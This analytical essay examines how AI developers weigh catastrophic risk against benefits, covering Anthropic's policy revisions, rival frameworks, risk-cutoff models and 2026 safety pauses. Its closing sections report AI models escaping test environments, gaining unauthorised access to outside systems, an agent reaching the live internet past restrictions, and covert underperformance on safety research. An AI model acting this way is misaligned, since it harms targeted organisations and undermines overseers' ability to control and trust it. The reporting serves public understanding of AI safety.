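Anthropic's policy also had an exception for competitors, which grew over time. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

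On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The introduction to the new version, 3.0, includes the aim that the benefits of the company's models should exceed their costs to the world. Anthropic removed language implying that it would pause whenever it could not keep risk acceptable. It also separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, it still promises to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

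Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published, nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) requires each report to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, both for each threat and overall, and to explain whether and why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy contains no formula for weighing the two, no maximum probability of catastrophe, and no rule about whose benefits count.

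### When the argument depends on rivals

Anthropic may also defend a decision on the basis of marginal risk, arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems unavoidably create. If it relies partly on this argument when the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

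The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company. The board and the trust must both approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, as when the company justifies a higher risk by pointing to a rival's carelessness. No such rule covers a decision that relies mainly on large benefits, so the two officials can decide on their own that a cure for cancer justifies a higher risk. This gap is odd because an exaggerated estimate of benefits can raise acceptable risk just as much.

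An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. The commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes the lead is significant |
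| All close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first commitment fits the earlier timing rule, under which a developer far ahead of its rivals should accept less risk. But neither commitment to delay applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In version 3.1, it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

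The rules on benefits and marginal risk in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* are essentially the same as in version 3.1. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was the latest version Anthropic listed as of mid-November 2026. Version 3.2 had given the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 revised the thresholds for new biological weapons and automated research. In version 3.4 the company also promised complete reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before.

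### Was the change justified?

Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this situation had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also explains that its thresholds were harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but such ambiguous evidence made a weak case for action. Some of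 the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended its move away from implied promises to pause. Williams and Freund report that he calls this the biggest change in the new version and thinks sufficient regulation unlikely. They also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. A company has less reason to hide a high risk if it can report the risk without having to stop.

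This is an advantage, but weighing risk against benefits also gives a company that wants to go ahead a reason to exaggerate the benefits or its rivals' recklessness. Outsiders will find either claim hard to check.

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively. They feared that Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to high risk would alarm people much less than a pause. Some people had lost trust in the company because it had let them think the old promise was binding. Other companies might weaken their own promises without adding new ones. They also thought that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. Anthropic sets those goals itself and largely judges its own progress toward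 them.

They became more positive on closer study. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception for competitors had already made the old promise conditional. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and add new forms of disclosure, rather than keep it and either fall behind or use the exception. No other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed, and the reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

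Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but the old wording set a default as well as describing what Anthropic expected to do. As they point out, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards unless it had a reason to lower them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and needs a reason to raise them. Anthropic expects that the evidence about rivals will often be unclear, and in those cases the default will frequently decide the outcome.

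### The first months of Risk Reports

In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its verdict from February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company also raised its risk rating for smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" (SC Media, 2026, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*). A company that wanted only to look safe would have had little reason to publish either change.

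METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the main conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers cannot fully judge METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this removal.

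Weighing catastrophic risk against benefits is easy while the company and its reviewer both consider the risk low, because modest benefits are enough to justify the risk. Harder cases may come soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

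Later that month the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It was evidently still willing to pause after dropping its promise to do so. But a company that pauses general release can still use its models internally, where they could speed up the next generation of AI.

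### Benefits and competitors in other companies' frameworks

The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all take competitors or benefits into account, in different ways. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework centrally tests whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, so large benefits do not directly excuse a model that fails this test. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival. This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but being slightly more careful than a reckless rival would not make it safe.

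Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 to balance protection with access and innovation. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its use of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protections. This gives it a lot of freedom, because it did not specify how many companies would have to adopt them.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promises to consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release AI. The framework's strictest rule requires Meta to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if Meta cannot reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on marginal risk. If a rival had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model would no longer be the only way to carry it out, and the rule might not apply.

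### Larger gains and reckless rivals

A company may accept more risk because the gains have grown or because its rivals are careless. These reasons affect acceptable risk differently, though people often treat them as one.

Larger gains raise the cutoff directly. With a baseline of 90, doubling the gain from 10 to 20 raises it from 10% to 18%.

Reckless rivals do not necessarily raise the level of risk a developer should accept. Suppose rivals' systems carry a 20% risk of catastrophe whatever the developer does, and its own system would add a separate risk p. Let B be the value of a surviving world without the developer's system, and S its value with it. If the developer holds back, the world is worth 80% × B on average. If it goes ahead, the world is worth 80% × (1 − p) × S. The 80% cancels out, so the cutoff for p is 1 − B/S, the same as without rivals. A system with a 5% risk raises the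 total risk by four percentage points if the rivals' risk is 20%, but by only one point if their risk is 80%. The smaller increase does not strengthen the case for going ahead, because the world is also only a quarter as likely to survive the rivals and enjoy any benefits.

The developer's effect on its rivals can change the cutoff. In the last three rows, the baseline is the original 90 and success is 100.

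| Situation | Highest risk the developer should add |
|---|---|
| No rivals | 10% |
| No rivals, and the gain is twice as large | 18% |
| Rivals carry a 20% risk whatever the developer does | 10% |
| The developer's presence cuts their risk from 20% to 15% | 15% |
| The developer's presence raises their risk from 20% to 22% | 7.7% |

If the developer makes its rivals safer, it could justify adding a risk of up to 5.9% even if its own system brought no other benefit. Anthropic's case for working at the frontier relies on a similar effect, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks recruits who join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He finds that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within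 months of its own.

This is decent evidence that companies copy each other's policies, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic has reduced the total risk, since Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks the company's record supports the strategy overall, but nobody has compared the size of the two effects. Copying can also weaken policies if each company cites the others' weaker promises when it loosens its own.

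A company that counts only its marginal risk should also count only its marginal benefits. If rivals would soon supply nine tenths of the improvement anyway, the baseline rises from 90 to 99 and the cutoff falls from 10% to 1%. A developer that weighs the whole value of curing cancer against only its own small addition to the danger will nearly always decide to go ahead. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its policy requires it to describe the benefits of continuing but does not require it to exclude benefits that others would provide.

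### A ceiling with weighing below it

Regulators can combine the two approaches by setting a ceiling and requiring developers to justify any risk below it, much as HSE does for industrial dangers. Under a 1% ceiling, a developer could release the cure at a risk of 0.5% but not the toy, whose benefits are too small to justify that risk. If the cure's risk were 3%, the developer would have to make it safer before releasing it.

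For most products, weighing risk against benefits and also setting a ceiling on risk works better than either approach alone. For a very large prize, however, the ceiling almost entirely determines how much risk is acceptable. If success is worth 1,000 and the baseline is 90, weighing alone would permit a risk of up to 91%, and any plausible ceiling would be lower. People who disagree about whether superintelligence could justify a 5% risk would still disagree about where to put the ceiling.

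Another compromise is to require a safety margin. A simple weighing lets a developer go ahead if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, or

(1 − p) × (S − B) > p × B

A regulator could instead require the gain to be k times the loss, to allow for exaggerated benefits and for people who never agreed to the risk. The cutoff is then

(S − B) / (S − B + k × B)

| Value of success (baseline 90) | Simple weighing | Gain must be ten times the loss |
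|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 180 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% |

The margin makes a large difference for moderate gains, but a big enough prize still justifies an enormous risk. To prevent that, a regulator would have to add a ceiling or raise the margin as the prize grows. If the margin, k, rose in proportion to the prize, the rule would become a fixed threshold that applies whatever the size of the prize.

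A company that adopts a ceiling by itself may have rivals without one, which is the problem that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. A government could impose the same ceiling on every developer in its territory, but it would need agreements with other governments to restrain developers abroad. The government could also let companies estimate the benefits and have an independent body decide whether those benefits justify the risk, as drug regulators do.

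## Who gains and who bears the risk

A company that decides for itself how much catastrophic risk to accept mainly counts its own gains and losses, while an independent regulator would count everybody's. The company's share of the gains may be much larger than its share of the losses.

### A developer's private cutoff

Let G be the total gain if a system works (the prize, S − B) and L the total loss if it causes a catastrophe. Society breaks even when the risk is G / (G + L). A developer that receives a share a of the gain and bears a share b of the loss comes out ahead on average when

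(1 − p) × a × G > p × b × L

so its private cutoff is

a × G / (a × G + b × L)

In the earlier example, a cure raises the value of the world from 90 to 100, so G is 10, L is 90 and society should accept a risk of up to 10%. A developer that receives a tenth of the gain and bears a hundredth of the loss would gain 1 or lose 0.9. If it cares only about itself, it should accept a risk of up to 53%.

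| Share of gain (a) | Share of loss (b) | Cutoff | Cutoff if the total gain is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (society) | 100% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 1% | 53% | 92% |
| 2% | 1% | 18% | 69% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.2% | 18% |

Only the ratio of a developer's share of the gain to its share of the loss matters to how much risk it accepts for a given prize. If its share of the gain is ten times its share of the loss, it accepts as much risk as society would for a prize ten times as large.

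The developer in the last row is more cautious than society should be, which can happen because inventors usually keep little of what their inventions are worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several American vaccine makers out of the market, and in 1986 Congress created a compensation fund partly to keep the others from leaving.

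A larger prize raises the developer's cutoff only if the developer gets some of the increase. If the total gain doubles to 20 but the developer still receives 1, society's cutoff rises to 18% and the developer's stays at 53%.

### When the developer dies too

The formula works best for disasters that a company can leave others to pay for, such as a cyberattack that does more damage than the company is worth. Extinction is different because the developers would die with everyone else. A selfish leader who expected to gain no more from the cure than other people do should accept the same maximum risk, 10%.

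Leaders may expect more, though. If success also brought fame and influence worth another 30, the leader would stand to gain 40 and lose 90, and the cutoff would be 31%. Money probably explains little of this, since a founder who is already very rich would benefit little from consuming more. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. Bostrom lists glory, influence and profit among the personal reasons some people may have for hurrying.

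Some leaders also believe that they would build AI more safely than anyone else. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that companies continue partly because they believe somebody else will build it anyway, and partly because they want to make a great deal of money. Such beliefs can be sincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Amodei was already debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, which is good evidence that his warnings are not a marketing trick. But someone who has worried about a danger for over a decade may also be unusually confident of being the right person to handle it.

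That confidence is a problem when several developers can each act alone. Suppose a system is too dangerous to launch, and each of five developers independently has a 1-in-5 chance of wrongly deciding it is safe enough. The chance that at least one launches is 67%. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

People who think the risk is too high may also leave. Alexander gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. He quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Departures like his can alert the public, but they leave the decisions to people who accept more risk.

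### What leaders have said about the trade

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has come closest to saying that the gains from AI justify a stated risk. At a conference in March 2024, he put the chance that AI ends humanity at around 10% or 20% and said the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. When he launched xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said he would like to be alive to see advanced AI arrive even if it turned out badly for humanity, so he seems to count witnessing it among the gains.

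Other leaders have described the gains and the danger together without saying whether the gains justify the danger. In January 2023 Altman said in an interview that the best case was almost too good to imagine and the worst was "lights out for all of us", but he gave no probabilities. In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, then stressed how well things could go otherwise. He was forecasting the risk for the whole world, and didn't say how much risk he would accept from Anthropic.

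Musk's claim is easy to defend if the choice is now or never. A 20% risk is then worth taking as long as success is worth at least 1.25 times the baseline, and most people who expect AI to cure diseases would agree that it is. It is much harder to show that taking the risk now is better than waiting for it to fall, and none of these statements includes an argument for that.

Some of their employees draw the opposite conclusion from similar odds. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an engineer at OpenAI, says nobody knows whether people will cure cancer, lose every job or end up "maybe all dead". He gives this uncertainty as a reason to proceed very carefully.

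### Old and young, rich and poor

Bostrom and Jones both find that people with less to lose should accept more risk. But in the now-or-never choice, age hardly matters when the prize is a 1,400-year life. Someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 96%, and someone with 10 years left, up to 99%.

Age matters much more when the launch can be delayed, because old people may die before it happens. The next table shows results from Bostrom's basic timing model, rerun with each person's own chance of dying this year. This version assumes that success brings a 1,400-year life of ordinary quality and that safety work reduces the danger by 10% each year.

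| Person | Chance of dying this year | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 22-year-old in a rich country | 0.07% | 0% |
| Around 40 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Around 60 | 1% | 8% |
| Around 80 | 5% | 32% |
| Seriously ill patient | 50% | 87% |

The 22-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects success to bring, so they gain nothing from launching this year instead of next. Impatience for a better life would give them a reason to hurry. At a 3% discount rate, the prospect of a limitlessly better life would raise their cutoff to 23%.

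Everyone has to live with the same launch date, so somebody has to choose between these cutoffs. If everyone had a veto, the acceptable risk would be zero. If people voted only on how long they expected to live, a worldwide vote would settle at around 1% or 2%, because the median adult is roughly 40. A planner who added up everyone's expected years would accept about 6%, because the old and the ill have much more to lose from a delay. It isn't obvious whether it is fairer to protect the healthy majority, as a vote does, or to give more weight to how much each person stands to gain or lose, as the planner does.

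In Jones's model, poorer people also accept more risk. With γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption justifies a risk of 13% for the average American and 26% for someone who consumes half as much. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger, because their lives are shorter.

However, poor people should accept more risk only if the gains reach them. If the poorer person's consumption rose by 10% instead of tenfold, the cutoff would fall from 26% to 3.5%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts. One comment reproduced in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is that the organisations developing AI are "often best positioned to capture its benefits".

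Jones extends his point to the poorest countries, but the model gives implausible results there. With γ = 2 and a ceiling of 7, well-being falls to zero at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and the model implies that they would be no worse off dead, which they plainly don't believe. The model is a reasonable guide to whether poverty raises or lowers acceptable risk, but we can't use it to decide how much risk to impose on the very poor.

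People's beliefs about the danger differ too. Roy Morgan (2025) polled 1,413 Australians and found that about one in four thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within two decades. Two people of the same age and income could disagree about going ahead simply because one thinks the risk is lower.

### A better universe as the prize

A developer's prize can also be moral. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks argues that total utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a vast future good. Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. If AIs can feel pleasure, and people can create far more AIs than there could ever be humans, a universe full of happy AIs might have the largest possible sum.

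Hendrycks worries that the people he names may have to choose between protecting human survival and preserving the chance of this enormous prize, though he doesn't claim that they want humanity to die out. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in charge of everything, a utilitarian might see the vote as making a terrible loss permanent and release an AI that could take over.

This kind of prize removes two of the usual reasons for caution, because total well-being has no ceiling and human extinction may no longer count as losing everything. In the formula (S − B) / (S − D), B is the value of the present world and D is the value of the bad outcome. If a universe of AIs without humans is worth more than the present world, D is greater than B and the cutoff is above 100%. Someone who believed this would go ahead in a now-or-never choice even if human extinction were certain.

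In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics reply that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's well-being. D would then be close to zero, and a utilitarian would have as much reason as anyone to solve alignment first. Another participant answers that an AI might do very well at securing its own well-being while wiping out humans. Nobody knows enough about AI sentience to settle the disagreement.

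A stronger reply is that utilitarians can wait. Someone who values a future lasting billions of years loses almost nothing from a year's delay, so the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* leads them to accept a catastrophic risk of at most about 1 in 100 million if humanity is safe in the meantime. Hendrycks's scenario is dangerous because his utilitarians fear that humans will permanently rule out the prize. If there is a 5% chance of this each year and safety work removes a tenth of the catastrophic risk, the highest risk they would accept rises to 33%.

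Giving up impartiality would not necessarily make developers more careful either. Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which weights people's well-being by how closely connected they are to us, so strangers in the distant future would count for little. Yet concern for future people lowered Bostrom's now-or-never cutoff from 97% to 1.3% in the case where success did nothing for later generations.

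The evidence that such beliefs affect companies' decisions is thin. Hendrycks documents many ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources, but members of that movement have also led efforts to prevent extinction. He also cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who guesses that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive.

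Hendrycks criticises utilitarians including Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to AIs that reflect carefully on philosophy. Writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), Adelstein calls a takeover by misaligned AI "certainly a serious risk" but thinks making AI go well involves much more than survival. Hendrycks suggests the government could eventually block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. A rule about who may launch a system, and at what risk, would be easier to enforce than a test of people's moral philosophy, and it would also restrain people who wanted money or power.

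### What the public would accept

The most direct evidence is a survey of 933 Australians described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

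These people are far more cautious than models of self-interest predict. Someone with 40 years left who counts all years equally should accept a 33% risk of death to gain 20 more. That person would refuse a 1% risk only if they thought the chance of getting the extra years was below 1 in 50. Distrust may explain some of the refusals, since only 23% of respondents trust technology companies to ensure AI is safe. But many people probably think a catastrophe would be worse than the sum of individual deaths, or simply reject the trade.

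The same survey found that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel calculates that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so this implies an average of 600,000 deaths a year from AI. That is a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,000 for each person in the world, slightly below the British regulator's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for the public. Aviation is an extremely strict standard, and people who demand it may not realise how many ordinary risks exceed it.

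Americans seem more divided about AI in general. In a survey published in July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits. The statement gives no probability of catastrophe, so people could reject it and still refuse a 1% risk.

Researchers' estimates of the danger are well above 1%. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety research are also the least worried. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

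### Liability, ownership and consent

Liability raises a developer's share of the loss. In the first example, the developer receives a tenth of the gain. If it also had to pay for a tenth of the damage, its cutoff would fall from 53% to society's 10%. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and no one could sue it after human extinction.

Insurance has similar limits. US law requires nuclear operators to insure each reactor and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, but the total cover is only around $16 billion. Compensating people in advance would be even harder for AI. If each American would need $100,000 to accept a 1% chance of death, a developer would have to pay about $34 trillion.

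The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a type of carelessness causes 100 small accidents for every $10 trillion catastrophe. A court could add $100 billion to the damages for each small accident, so that developers would pay for the risk of catastrophe while they still existed. This would give them a strong reason to be careful, as long as the small accidents happened before the catastrophe.

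Changing who owns the gains can limit the risk developers accept even when liability can't. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its nonprofit parent. Once investors reach such a cap, a larger prize no longer raises their private cutoff. In the first example, if the prize grew tenfold, a developer whose gain could never exceed 1 would keep a cutoff of 53%, while the cutoff for a developer without a cap would rise to 92%. Expectations of enormous profits were making OpenAI's cap more relevant when the company dropped it in its 2025 restructuring.

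Selling shares to the public spreads the gains more widely but doesn't give the people at risk a say. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can respond to the warning by not buying the shares, but people who never invest face the same danger without having that choice.

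If developers needed public consent, voters would decide how much risk was acceptable. They would need to know the odds, and many have only just heard them. Axios described an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely debate the chance of human extinction. The ballot question would also have to state what people would gain and what would happen if they waited. Someone might accept a 1% risk if the only alternative were giving up the gains forever, but refuse it if another year's work could halve the risk. A vote in the United States would also exclude most of the people who could die.

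## Evidence on what a delay costs and what it buys

Under the timing rule, whether a prize can wait depends on how fast safety work reduces the danger and how likely the developer is to lose the prize in the meantime. Nobody has measured either rate, but evidence from 2026 allows better guesses. That year, leading developers stopped some of their work to fix safety problems, researchers tested how well AI can do safety research, and companies published data on how fast they are progressing.

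### What developers would do with the time

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense" then, because developers could not have used the time well. Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He expects so much from an extra year or two of alignment work now because researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong.

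The comparison with bacteria goes too far, because some safety research on weak systems does apply to stronger ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Amodei and his colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs to do what people preferred. Developers later used the same basic method to make chatbots helpful, though the chatbots of 2023 were far more capable than those early systems. Amodei's argument is stronger for agents that work together to attack computers, since nobody could have studied that behaviour before models were capable of it.

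That behaviour is also why Amodei considers a slowdown urgent. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score well on a test. In September, Amodei wrote that he worried a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the slowdown has to begin almost immediately to gain the time he wants.

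Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that developers may need to slow down so that society can "harden" around new capabilities. Software companies could use the delay to find and fix flaws before attackers get equally strong models. This would help against misuse, but probably less against a system that escapes its developers' control.

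Some critics, including Lifland, doubt that a delay of a year or two is enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside their economic and social effects, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for the race to superintelligence. In his view, researchers could learn a lot from current models and still be unprepared for their successors.

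The disagreement greatly affects λ, the rate of safety progress. If two years of work would remove three quarters of the danger, λ is 50% a year. If it would remove only a tenth, λ is about 5%. Amodei gives no figure, but he thinks the extra time could "greatly reduce" the risk, which sounds much closer to 50% than to 5%.

### How fast safety research is advancing

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks used to train models, faster than it could check them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to these environments for about a month in April and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as letting models succeed by cheating.

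Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating to find out how much damage such flaws can do. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better in the same cybersecurity simulations. A month spent removing flawed environments therefore probably made later models safer.

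But the month's work left important gaps. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. Anthropic had largely overlooked these incidents in its security work in the spring. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the environments that automated monitors flagged. Nobody knows how to turn results like these into a percentage reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

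AI may speed up the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced these failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for a coin toss. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five or ten percentage points, so models may not have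 got worse, but there is no sign that they have improved.

If AI speeds up work only on failures that people can measure, safety progress will start fast and then slow down. Suppose half the danger comes from measurable failures and falls by 50% a year, while the other half comes from failures that are hard to measure and falls by 5% a year. The total danger falls by 27.5% in the first year but by only 8% in the fifth, because by then nearly all of it comes from the hard-to-measure failures. With a 10% yearly chance of losing a winner-take-all prize, the cutoff for acceptable risk rises from 27% to 55% over that period. This favours Amodei's delay of a year or two over a much longer one, unless the extra time lets researchers learn to measure the failures they can't measure now.

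Models may also put less effort into safety research than into capabilities research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. This matters because AI already does much of the research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. If agents speed up capabilities more than safety, safety falls further behind in each month of normal development, and slowing capabilities research becomes more valuable.

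### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities. The company used the time to strengthen and test its research systems and to monitor more of what its models do. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

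OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much money or time it had lost. It did estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. A company with a fixed supply of chips could therefore do about a sixth less of that activity. If all its progress depended on such work, it would lose two months a year, much more than it would from a two-week pause. The actual loss is probably smaller, because monitoring doesn't cover everything that developers use chips for.

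The August improvements did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed models could not do this. OpenAI stopped the affected training run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

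The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*. These tests uncovered further weaknesses, which the company describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

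OpenAI spent both pauses mainly on containing and monitoring its models. This makes it harder for a model with bad goals to do damage, but doesn't improve its goals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but warned that companies still seemed to lack "serious preventative controls" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The September escape, less than three weeks later, supports his warning. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that keeping humans in charge will take more than one company's temporary pause.

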